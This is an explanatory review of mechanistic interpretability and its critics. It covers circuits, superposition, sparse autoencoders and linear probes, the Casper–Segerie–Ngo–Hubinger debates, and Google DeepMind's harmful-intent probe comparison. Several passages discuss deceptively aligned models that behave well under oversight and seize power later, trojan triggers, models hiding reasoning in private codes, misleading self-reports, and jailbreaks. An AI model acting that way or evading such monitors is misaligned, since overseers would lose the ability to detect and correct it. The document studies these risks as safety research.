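# Critiques of the circuits program and of mechanistic interpretability's case for AI safety

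## Before 2023: what the circuits program set out to do and how it was meant to make AI safer

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A neural network does arithmetic in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products, and usually passes on zero if the sum is negative (a step called ReLU). The numbers that the inner layers compute for a given input are called activations. People don't choose the weights themselves. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are good, so engineers can see every number in a model and still not know how it recognises a dog.

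Chris Olah and colleagues began the circuits program at OpenAI, and Olah later continued it at Anthropic. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Olah compared a trained network to a compiled program whose source code never existed. The circuits program aims to produce something like that code. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the field's goal as a complete specification of what a network computes, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. It gives AI safety as a strong motive, because people who could read a model's computations might be able to check whether it is safe. Since 2023, critics have argued that the program's researchers showcase their best examples, that its methods will not work on large models, and that simpler tools serve safety better.

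### Features, circuits and universality

In *Zoom In*, the program's founding essay, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks, all of which they labelled speculative. The first is that networks contain features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, or in the simplest case a single neuron. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and that a patient reader can work out what a circuit computes from those weights. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits appear in different models trained for different tasks.

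Their main example was a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full range.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, four of which come from observing how the neurons respond. When the researchers optimised an image to excite one of the neurons as much as possible, the result showed curves. Photographs from ImageNet, the collection used in training, excited the neuron strongly when they contained curves at its preferred orientation. Artificial curves excited it only near that orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the researchers slowly rotated a picture, one detector stopped responding as the next in the family began to.

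The remaining arguments are based on how the neurons are connected. A curve detector draws mainly on simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights from one simple curve detector form a 5-by-5 grid, with one weight for each nearby position in the image, and the large positive weights lie along a curve. So the later neuron fires when small pieces of curve line up into a longer one, and pieces with the opposite orientation inhibit it. In later layers, circle and spiral detectors use the curve detectors as one would expect. The researchers also set all the weights of a curve circuit by hand, using only their understanding of it, and the result largely mimicked the original neurons.

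This evidence is strong, but it concerns a small object. Olah and colleagues granted that some rare other stimulus might also excite the neurons, and that they did not know what many of the smaller weights were for. But they held that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change, a standard that could prove them wrong. Their evidence for universality was much weaker. They had seen curve detectors in several other vision models, including AlexNet and VGG19, and called this evidence anecdotal. Universality matters because if features recur across models, work on one model carries over to the next. If they mostly don't, researchers would have to pick a few important models and, in the essay's words, "hope they stop changing every year".

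### Superposition

Unlike the curve detectors, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The optimised images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets rather than a feature they share. Such polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

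Olah and colleagues also found a neuron in the middle of the network that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition. It lets the network store more features than a layer has dimensions, and it works in this case as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

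In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reproduced the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. They generated lists of artificial features, passed each list through a layer with fewer dimensions than features, and trained the network to reconstruct the list. In a network with five features and two dimensions, when the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it represented more than two, with some interference between them. A version without the final ReLU never represented more than two, however rarely the features were active.

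An example with three features in two dimensions shows the mechanism. Features A, B and C each have a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120 degrees apart. Projecting the activations onto a feature's direction gives a reading of how active that feature is. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so when A alone is active at strength 1, the reading along A is 1 and the readings along B and C are both −0.5.

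| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along A | Reading along B | Reading along C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

A ReLU turns the false negative readings into zeros, so the network perfectly recovers a feature that is active alone. Errors occur only when features are active together. If A and B are both active, each reads at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out and the layer's activations are zero. These errors matter little when the features are rarely active together. Each feature in the triangle takes up two-thirds of a dimension by the measure Elhage and colleagues used.

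An inspector who goes through this layer one neuron at a time would see that neuron 1 goes up for A and down for both B and C. Neuron 2 does not respond to A and moves in opposite directions for B and C. No neuron stands for B or for C, so the inspector could study both neurons at length without finding either feature. The features lie along directions, and there is no list of those directions. A real layer has thousands of neurons, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A feature that matters for safety and is active once in a billion words could lie along any of them.

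Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure that the neat geometry would. Olah expected language models to have a lot more superposition than vision models because the features they represent are much rarer. Vertical edges are everywhere in photographs, while Olah's own name, which many language models have learned, might appear once in a hundred million words or less often.

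### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

One possible solution was to train models that have no superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried this and gave it up, as they report in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time, because a model can predict text better when a neuron represents two things ambiguously than when it represents one exactly and the other not at all. So they left the language model unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for the feature directions after training.

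An SAE is a small second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activations of one layer on one piece of text. The encoder computes a much longer list of numbers $\mathbf{f}$, and the decoder uses that list to build an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the original:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e)$$

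$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Here $W_e$ and $W_d$ are weight matrices and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are constant offsets, all of them learned. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. It has a strength, which is one number in $\mathbf{f}$, and a direction, which is one column of $W_d$. Researchers hope that each latent matches one feature of the model. (Bricken and colleagues simply call the latents "features", which takes the hope for granted.) Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

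$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the strengths of all the latents, which penalises using many of them, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy the penalty is. The columns of $W_d$ must have length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without using fewer latents, by shrinking every strength and lengthening the columns to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

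The triangle shows why the penalty is needed. Suppose the dictionary holds the directions A, B and C. The activations (1, 0) equal A alone, but they also equal 2A + B + C, because the three directions sum to zero. Both descriptions have the same reconstruction error, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. If features really are sparse, the description with the lowest penalty should tend to be the true one.

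Bricken and colleagues tried this on a language model with a single layer of 512 such neurons, using 8 billion sets of activations and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. The latents they found included some for Arabic script and several for different kinds of base64, a way of writing data as text. They did not find a satisfactory numerical measure of whether an SAE had worked, because nobody knows the true features of a language model to check the latents against. Researchers tested how well SAEs work in later experiments.

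Those experiments often compare SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations using labelled examples, such as statements marked true or false. Training a probe gives a single direction for a property chosen in advance, while training an SAE requires no labels and gives a whole dictionary of directions.

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, argued that relying on probes alone can mislead. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to look for a dog-head detector in some layer of a vision model. The probe may succeed even if the layer has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, since those together predict a dog's head well. The researcher would then have good evidence for a detector that isn't there. Olah proposed starting from features and weights, where researchers can settle whether a statement is true, and building claims about larger structures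 on top of them.

### The safety case

*Interpretability Dreams*, which Olah published in May 2023, describes a "north star" for the research, a goal that this foundation would serve. For safety, people would like to be able to say that a model will never lie to them or manipulate them. Ordinary testing cannot establish this because it measures average performance on a chosen set of inputs, while people worry about the worst case, which may occur on inputs unlike any the testers thought of.

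Olah wanted to turn such promises into formal claims without exceptions, and had described the idea in the talk three months earlier. People want to be able to say, roughly, that the model will never deliberately do X in any situation it could be in. Nobody can check every situation, so Olah proposed to claim instead that none of the model's features take part in its deliberately doing X. This can then be restated as a claim about the circuits to which the features belong. A model has a great many features, but their number is finite, so with a complete list one could in principle check them all.

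Enumerative safety is the idea of checking a model by listing all its features and finding no dangerous ones. Elhage and colleagues set it out in 2022 as the most promising path they saw to ruling out harmful behaviour or catching problems that nobody had thought to look for. They had in mind a subtler claim than the absence of a "deception" feature, for instance that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. A model that knows about the world has to represent deception, if only to understand a novel.

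The plan depends on the list of features being complete, so the program spent much of its effort on superposition. Olah named scale as the other large obstacle but was more optimistic about it. Features often come in families, like curve detectors with different orientations, so even a very long list might have an order that people can understand. AI systems might also do much of the labelling, though Olah was uneasy about trusting one AI to audit another. Olah called the idea "vague, highly speculative" and thought there was a significant chance it wouldn't work.

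Other hopes for interpretability were less ambitious. Neel Nanda, then a researcher at Anthropic, listed about twenty in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), a post that took one to three hours to write. A theory of impact is an account of how a line of research would reduce the risk from advanced AI. Four of those on Nanda's list matter most for the later dispute.

In auditing, the use closest to Olah's guiding goal, developers check a trained model for aims they did not intend and release it only if they are confident that it is safe. Auditing for deception is narrower, checking only for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under oversight while holding aims its developers would reject. Nanda thought this would be much easier than a full audit, and that researchers might plausibly manage it just by identifying the circuits in random parts of a model.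 It was the fallback in case interpretability proved harder than hoped.

The other two don't require judging a finished model. Interpretability might help researchers predict future systems by uncovering principles that hold as models grow. Nanda's example was induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. They form suddenly during training, which suggests that models can gain abilities abruptly. Interpretability might also speed up alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and even a partial understanding of a model would help. When a model gives a bad answer, researchers could look inside, see what went wrong, and learn faster than from the answer alone.

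When a small discussion group rated the list, the force-multiplier came first, auditing for deception second, auditing third and prediction seventh. Nanda warned readers not to take the scores seriously, but they reflected a disagreement about when to use interpretability tools. Nanda favoured auditing finished models, arguing that training gives a model no feedback about how its thoughts are represented, so a deceptive model with flawless outputs might still have internals that are easy to read. Nanda feared that using the same tools during training would put pressure on the model until the tools stopped working. Others in the group still preferred to use them during training, hoping to steer a model away from deception while it was too unsophisticated to fool them.

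## 2023: the objections of Stephen Casper and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, and the replies

Nanda's list set out what interpretability might do for safety. In February, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of twelve posts that asked whether interpretability was doing any of those things. Six months later, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who founded the ML4Good training camps and now directs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), criticized the theories of impact themselves in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023).

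### The engineer's test

Casper judged a tool by how much it helps an engineer find and fix the fault in a misbehaving model, compared with whatever else the engineer could have used. A method gets no extra credit for being difficult or beautiful. He named three things a useful tool might let people do: predict how a model will handle unusual inputs, change its behaviour by guided edits to its weights, or replace it with a simpler program that does the same work. An explanation isn't enough if it merely looks right to the people who wrote it.

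In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Casper described interpretability as one of the few approaches that could characterise faults that ordinary tests miss. One such fault is a trojan, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only in response to a particular trigger. Deceptive alignment could look much the same from outside. But most interpretability research in the AI safety community aimed at basic understanding, and Casper thought that applications would show sooner whether the work was making progress.

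In the sequence, Casper makes four criticisms of mechanistic work in particular, the first of which is cherry-picking. He compared the vivid optimised images on the cover of a 2017 article by Olah and colleagues with a random set from a deep layer of a similar network, and found the random ones much harder to describe. A network has so many neurons and weights that a patient researcher will find some that look like a coherent circuit, and *Zoom In* made no correction for the number of candidates. Even a subnetwork that performs a task on its own may not perform it inside the full network, since Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that one can "train" a network just by deleting the weights that don't help with a task.

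This charge does not apply to the curve detectors. Casper granted that the detailed work on them left little room for doubt about how they function, but objected to the choice of task. The network builds curves out of edges, which people could guess almost at once. Engineers use neural networks for problems whose solutions nobody can write down, and Casper expected the dangerous failures of advanced systems to have causes that are equally hard to guess.

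The choice of examples can hide the limits of an explanation, as with a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Wang and colleagues (2022) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". They concluded that the model finds all the names so far, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that is left. In Casper's counterexample, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model has to complete a sentence about whom Bob gives roller skates to. Bob and Charlie each occur twice, so the rule gives "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie". The circuit may be real, but it explains the model's behaviour only on the kind of sentence that the researchers chose, not its general ability.

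Casper's objection about scale follows from the use of easy tasks. The hard part of explaining a network is thinking of a good hypothesis, which a human expert can do for easy tasks but not for a large model doing something complicated. Casper therefore argued that the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise is automating the search for hypotheses. One reader thought this was too strict, since people could still contribute insights as long as the human labour required grew much more slowly than the network.

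The last charge was that mechanistic work had produced no competitive tools. Casper asked readers how impressed they would be if circuits researchers had removed the neurons responsible for a model's biases, or had found hundreds of images that fool a classifier when pasted into a picture. Researchers using other methods had already done both. Casper made a similar complaint about Anthropic's work on SAEs a year later, in *EIS XIII* (2024).

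### Two networks that the researchers did not choose

To avoid the problem of hand-picked tasks, Casper also set a challenge using two small networks, each trained to sort its inputs into two classes by a secret rule. Contestants had to recover the rule and explain how the network worked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn answered both parts, spending about 24 working hours on each, not counting the write-up.

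The first network labelled images of handwritten digits. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, found that one layer of 200 neurons contained 48 that respond to images resembling a particular handwritten "1" and 31 that respond to images resembling its negative, with dark and light swapped. The other 121 did nothing useful. If either group fires strongly, the network outputs 1; otherwise it outputs 0. This rule matched the network's output on 96.2% of images.

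They then tested the explanation by causal scrubbing, which replaces each neuron's activation with the one it had on a different input, chosen so that the swap shouldn't change the output if the explanation is right. After the swaps, 93% to 94% of the labels stayed the same. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but expressed some regret about publishing the image of the "1" as a hint. One person had used the hint to find the rule just by playing with the network.

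The second network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in language models. It took two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the secret rule was a short program with conditions on squares, roots and remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no such program in the network. Each number shifts the activations along two directions, and the network answers 1 when the total passes a threshold on both. That description matched 97.4% of the network's answers. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from the network, because it had mostly memorised its training examples and filled in the gaps between them.

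Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk" but drew a pessimistic conclusion. Much of the hope for mechanistic interpretability depends on networks learning something like programs. If they mostly interpolate between examples, there may be no neat algorithm to find. Casper expected very little progress on thoroughly explaining how large models do tasks that nobody had hand-picked. The solvers didn't see a loss for the field, because they had wanted to know what the network was doing and had found out.

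The solvers have the stronger argument on the narrow point, because a safety inspector needs to know what a model does, whatever rule produced its training labels. It is harder to say how far Casper's conclusion extends. The second network had trained on half of the 12,769 possible inputs, and memorising works well under those conditions. Yet Nanda and colleagues had found a genuine algorithm in a similar small transformer trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock). What a network learns seems to depend on the task, and two toy networks are not enough to show which case is typical of large models.

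### Is it better to do without interpretability?

Segerie's main claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. In 2023 researchers had found strings of text that broke the safeguards of leading chatbots without studying the models' internals. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion simply measured how close a picture was to a list of forbidden concepts. Segerie expected that if Google DeepMind ever announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would have done so mostly through ordinary prompting.

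Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that this is the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Ngo would look for deep problems, fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from reality, and he thought interpretability offered all three. Segerie answered that this argument proves too much, and that judging a research agenda requires looking at its particular difficulties. Casper sided with Segerie, saying that everyone would like to understand neural networks better, but that the existing research didn't seem to be achieving this in a way that would help safety any time soon.

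Ngo's argument is a good reason for the field to exist, but it doesn't help decide how many people should work in it. The two sides were closer on that question than they sounded. Segerie reported that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training course in AI safety, were about interpretability, and Ngo agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

Abram Demski, another safety researcher, read Segerie's post while considering whether to do more interpretability work and was mostly unpersuaded. Demski wrote that much of it amounts to saying that existing work is unimpressive, which is weak evidence that the theories of impact are wrong, because people could do better work. Demski was interested in finding the part of a model that represents its goal and redirecting it to a better goal, an idea that Segerie had called promising and hardly criticised.

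### Predicting future systems and catching deception

Some of Segerie's objections do address the theories directly. Nanda's example of prediction was the sudden appearance of induction heads, but Segerie pointed out that researchers can detect this jump without looking inside the model. They measured the loss (the model's prediction error) throughout training and asked the model to copy random strings, which it couldn't do at first and later could. Interpretability explained the jump afterwards. The same happened with grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly begins to generalise. One commenter replied that nobody claims current methods can predict the future, and that this might change if researchers could reverse-engineer a model like GPT-4. This is a fair defence of the hope that interpretability will eventually allow prediction, but it implies that there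 was no evidence for that hope yet.

Nanda's fallback for dealing with deception had been to identify circuits in random parts of a model. Segerie couldn't see how finding something like the circuit for names in GPT-2 small would help. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had divided progress in interpretability into eight levels, and only the last two offer a defence against deception. Segerie placed the field at level two. Hubinger had also argued that a deceptive model might not be thinking about deception while someone inspects it. It might have learned only that pleasing an overseer is a good general policy, and form a plan to seize power only when an opportunity arises, in which case the inspector would have no plan to find.

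Segerie preferred to read what models write. He argued that a network is unlikely to plan a takeover in one pass (the computation that produces a single word or piece of a word), so it will have to reason in steps, and people can read those steps if it writes them in English. Fabien Roger, who had set out this hypothesis in detail, gave it a 20% chance of being true. Segerie put it at about 60% and wanted developers and regulators to help make it true, for instance by rewarding models for sound intermediate steps and preventing them from developing private codes. Among other approaches, he also favored adversarial training (searching for inputs that make a model fail, then training on them), tests for dangerous capabilities, and technical work for AI governance.

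Hubinger objected that Segerie had quoted only half of the argument. Catching deception with interpretability is very hard, but Hubinger thought that the alternatives were harder still, because a model doesn't have to write its deception down in a form that people can recognise. Segerie knew of experiments in which models gave misleading accounts of their own reasoning, so the dispute was about whether interpretability or reading a model's written reasoning, both unreliable, was more likely to improve.

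Vaintrob's later essay *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* addresses the more general worry that a capable model could defeat any inspection. Vaintrob grants that this is possible in principle, because a program can use cryptography to hide what it does from everyone. But training finds programs that can be learned step by step, and these are unlikely to be the best hidden of all possible programs. Similarly, no method can verify every possible program, yet software engineers do verify important ones, including versions of the Linux kernel.

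### Can a list of features show that a model is safe?

Segerie considered enumerative safety "doomed from the start", mainly because danger doesn't belong to single features. A feature for guns, for example, may mean that the model is dangerous, or just that it can recognise a gun. People worry about broad abilities such as hacking, or about a model's awareness of its own situation. That awareness probably draws on ordinary features for the date, the place and the user's needs, and removing those would make the model less useful. A system might also deceive people through the way its parts interact with each other and with the world, even if none of the parts is deceptive. In one of Segerie's examples, a model follows a recipe book, so its behaviour depends on the book as well as the network.

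Olah had already moved the plan from features to circuits. Segerie dismissed this as the same idea in other words, which seems too quick. A claim about circuits could in principle distinguish a model that uses its gun feature to label photographs from one that uses it to plan a shooting. Such a claim doesn't help with the recipe book, however, because a list of a network's circuits doesn't include the contents of a book the network hasn't processed.

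Segerie's other main objection was that nobody had defined a feature precisely. Superposition makes this worse, because it leaves anyone inspecting a model with far too many directions to search. A commenter replied that "gene" and "species" are fuzzy concepts too, yet biologists have learned a great deal with them. This works as a defence of the science but is weaker as a defence of a safety guarantee, which needs a complete list of features. One can't show that the list is complete without knowing what counts as a feature.

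Vaintrob agrees that understanding a model down to its neurons is neither likely nor desirable, and proposes to do without it. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking how its crystals vibrate, because the small-scale details affect the large structure only through a few quantities such as strain and heat. Neural networks might separate into levels in the same way, with simple copying circuits at a lower level and something like reasoning, along with deception, at a higher one. If only a few high-level behaviours are active at each word, checking them all could take little work. Nobody had shown that networks separate this cleanly, and Vaintrob calls the story a "plausible myth".

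Vaintrob is most sympathetic to the worry that powerful AI will arrive before the methods are ready, and doesn't think any of these hopeful stories is more than 50% likely. Vaintrob offers them only to show that some fundamental interpretability research is worth doing. Segerie had already said that at least some people should work on it.

### How much understanding would be enough?

Two of Segerie's examples show how partial the best explanations were. The circuit for names in GPT-2 small explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John", but not why those two names were the candidates. It covers a single word of output, and Segerie estimated that following the full analysis would take a three-hour video. The other example is a causal-scrubbing study of induction heads in a two-layer model. After refining their hypothesis four times, the researchers restored 86% of the loss, meaning that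 the scrubbed model kept 86% of the original's advantage over one with randomly shuffled activations. They didn't expect to reach a hypothesis that people could fully understand.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained in the comment thread why 86 per cent may not be a lot. He thought mechanistic interpretability would probably have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, because simpler methods that study a model from the top down compete with it on questions such as whether a model is deceptively aligned. Success would mean dividing a model into parts, choosing one at random to rule out cherry-picking, and almost always being able to explain it well.

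"Well" means that the explanation accounts for 90% of the optimisation that training put into the part. Greenblatt's test was whether such explanations could be used to build a model as good as the original would have been with 90% of its training compute. This is much stricter than it sounds, because a small increase in loss can correspond to a large reduction in compute. Suppose a model's loss is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.05. A model trained with 90% of the compute has a loss only about 0.5% higher than the original, while a model with a 10% higher loss is only as good as one trained with about 15% of the compute. Greenblatt therefore expected a sufficient explanation to recover well over 99% of the loss. By Greenblatt's estimate, the work on curve detectors had recovered about 50% of the loss, which probably represents less than a tenth of the optimisation.

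The explanation would also be enormous. Greenblatt guessed that human concepts might make it up to 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters (weights and other learned numbers), at 10 bits per word, that leaves at least 100 million words. The figure implies one bit of information per parameter:

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{parameters} \times 1\ \text{bit}}{1{,}000} = 10^{9}\ \text{bits}$$

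$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{bits}}{10\ \text{bits per word}} = 10^{8}\ \text{words}$$

At 500 words a page, this comes to 200,000 pages. One bit per parameter is a low estimate, since developers often store each in 16 bits. If all 16 carried information, the explanation would run to 3.2 million pages. No person could read it, so people would have to query it with software, presumably including other AI systems.

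Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind mostly agreed with Greenblatt but defended a wider range of interpretability work, including work that could help without explaining a whole model. He saw interpretability mainly as a source of new tools for other safety methods. In debate, for example, where two AI systems argue in front of a judge, interpretability might let each system criticise the other's internal reasoning as well as its stated arguments. It might also identify the facts a model's decision depends on, which would help testers construct inputs that make the model fail.

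Redwood Research had tried a crude version of the second idea, using a tool that highlights the most influential words in a text. It trained a classifier to spot descriptions of injuries, and cut the share the classifier missed on ordinary test data from 2.5% to 0.003%. But people using the tool could still find a new failure in 26 minutes, compared with 13 before. Segerie counted this as a negative result for robustness.

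### Possible harms

Segerie also thought that interpretability might make things worse. An attractive explanation can give people a false sense of control, and earlier methods that highlight the important pixels in an image had often proved misleading. Interpretability research at large AI companies might make their other work seem more respectable. Most seriously, a better understanding of networks could help developers build more powerful ones. Making networks more powerful is easier than making them safer, because capability is easier to measure.

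*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) provides some evidence for the last point. It credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better network designs and offers this as a reason to value the field, though it is a benefit only if one wants AI to advance faster.

Shah replied that these objections apply to much more than interpretability, since any technique for building aligned models might also help capabilities, and any technique that trains a model against a detector might teach it to fool the detector. Shah suspected that Segerie really wanted a very long pause in AI development and should have written a post against almost all alignment research. Segerie largely accepted this, saying that governance work seemed more important than most alignment work and that interpretability had been a conveniently narrow target.

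### What Segerie thought later

In a later review looking back over 2024, Segerie gave a rough probability that each claim in the post had been right.

| Claim in the 2023 post | Segerie's later probability that it was right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability does not predict future systems well | Over 90% |
| Models will probably reason in English and can't take over in a single pass | 70–90% |
| Whatever one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it | 30–70% |
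| Auditing for deception with interpretability is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Listing all of a model's features is not feasible | 30–70% |
| Successful interpretability could do harm by advancing capabilities | 10–30% |
| The world is not coordinated enough for public interpretability research | Under 10% |

SAEs and methods that steer a model by adding directions to its activations had worked better than Segerie expected. Segerie now allowed that enumerative safety might be an end point for the field, but still saw no clear way to argue from an SAE that a model is safe. If a model misbehaves only on a secret trigger, an SAE trained on data without the trigger may reveal nothing. Segerie now thought it was too strong to call auditing for deception with interpretability "out of reach", but still considered such audits much simpler without it. Segerie still couldn't name a mechanistic technique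 that beat the more classical ones at a practical task on a model of realistic size.

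## 2024 to early 2026: sparse autoencoders tested against simpler methods

In May 2024, Anthropic moved from training SAEs on small research models to training them on a commercial one, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported latents in the model's activations that seemed to match recognisable things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and bugs in code. Turning up a latent changed what the model wrote. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version that kept bringing up the bridge.

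Casper had made ten predictions about the paper two weeks earlier. He was 99% sure, for instance, that people would judge by eye whether the text that activates a latent seemed coherent. According to the Manifold prediction market *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, the first three items on the list clearly happened and the other seven, mostly engineering uses, did not. In *EIS XIII*, Casper called the experiments brilliant but wrote that the paper "underperformed my expectations". He had begun to worry that "safety washing", or research that mainly makes a company look responsible, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. The market was on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year, on a model roughly as good as Sonnet, and it resolved to "no".

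*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the labels given to latents can be misleading, pointing out that most of the time when the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The label comes from the examples that activate the latent most strongly. Anyone who used such a latent to detect the topic it is named for would get mostly false positives, unless they ignored all but the strongest activations.

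### Google DeepMind's test

Casper had wanted researchers to compare interpretability tools with the other tools an engineer could use. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published such a comparison in March 2025. Nanda and Shah, who had both defended interpretability research in the earlier debates, were co-authors. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching deceptive alignment, they should already be useful for something easier. The team looked for a task it could describe without mentioning interpretability, and on which it expected SAEs to have an advantage.

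The task was to use activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, an open chat model from Google, to tell whether a user's prompt had harmful intent. Harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, which is used to test safeguards, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (wordings meant to get a model to drop its safeguards) to some harmful prompts and wrapped some harmful-looking text in innocent requests, such as counting its words. There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples of the same kind. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test had 3,850 examples from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different innocent requests.

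Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do well on the OOD test because a sparse probe uses only a few latents. An ordinary linear probe can put some weight on every number in the layer, so it can rely on any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless training prompts. If harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and the SAE has a latent for each, then a sparse probe should find those latents and have little room to rely on accidental differences.

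The team measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD test. Probes on a single latent did much worse and couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and also did well on the validation data, but they did worse than the linear probe on the OOD test, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Because the SAEs had learned from general text, the team fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

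In another experiment, which helps locate the problem, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations. The table shows how much this lowered AUROC.

| SAE | Training data | Validation data | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 means that the probe ranks about one pair of prompts in 20 the wrong way round, instead of about one in 1,000. These probes could use the whole reconstruction, so restricting probes to a few latents can't explain the loss. The SAE's reconstruction had lost information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts, which are the ones a safety monitor most needs to handle.

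The linear probe performed so well that an SAE could at best have tied with it. The team would still have considered a near-tie encouraging if the SAE had achieved it in a different way, but the results were not that close.

### Why the linear probe won

Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes. The SAE might learn the relevant concepts imprecisely or miss some of them, in which case better training could help. It might also have equally good latents for the accidental cues and the real ones, so a sparse probe would not favor the real ones. Or harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If so, even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it.

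A made-up example shows how much this last possibility could matter. Suppose that 100 independent latents each carry a little information about harmful intent, with an average activation 0.4 standard deviations higher on harmful prompts. A probe that adds up $k$ of them separates the two groups by $0.4\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations. If the activations follow a bell curve, its AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.4\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

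where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. One latent scores 0.61, 20 latents score 0.90, and all 100 score 0.998. The SAE in this example is flawless, and a sparse probe on it still loses badly. This can't be the whole explanation of the DeepMind result, though, because 20 latents were enough on familiar prompts.

The team ended up unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on such a test, so the result is weak evidence about whether SAEs find a model's real features. It is better evidence about their usefulness, because a developer who wants to detect harmful requests can get a nearly perfect detector by training a linear probe, which takes little compute.

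SAEs did help reveal an accidental cue in the data. Early on, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because all the harmful prompts were instructions and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental cues before running the comparison, which also helped the linear probes, since they would presumably have learned the same cues. The published comparison therefore somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

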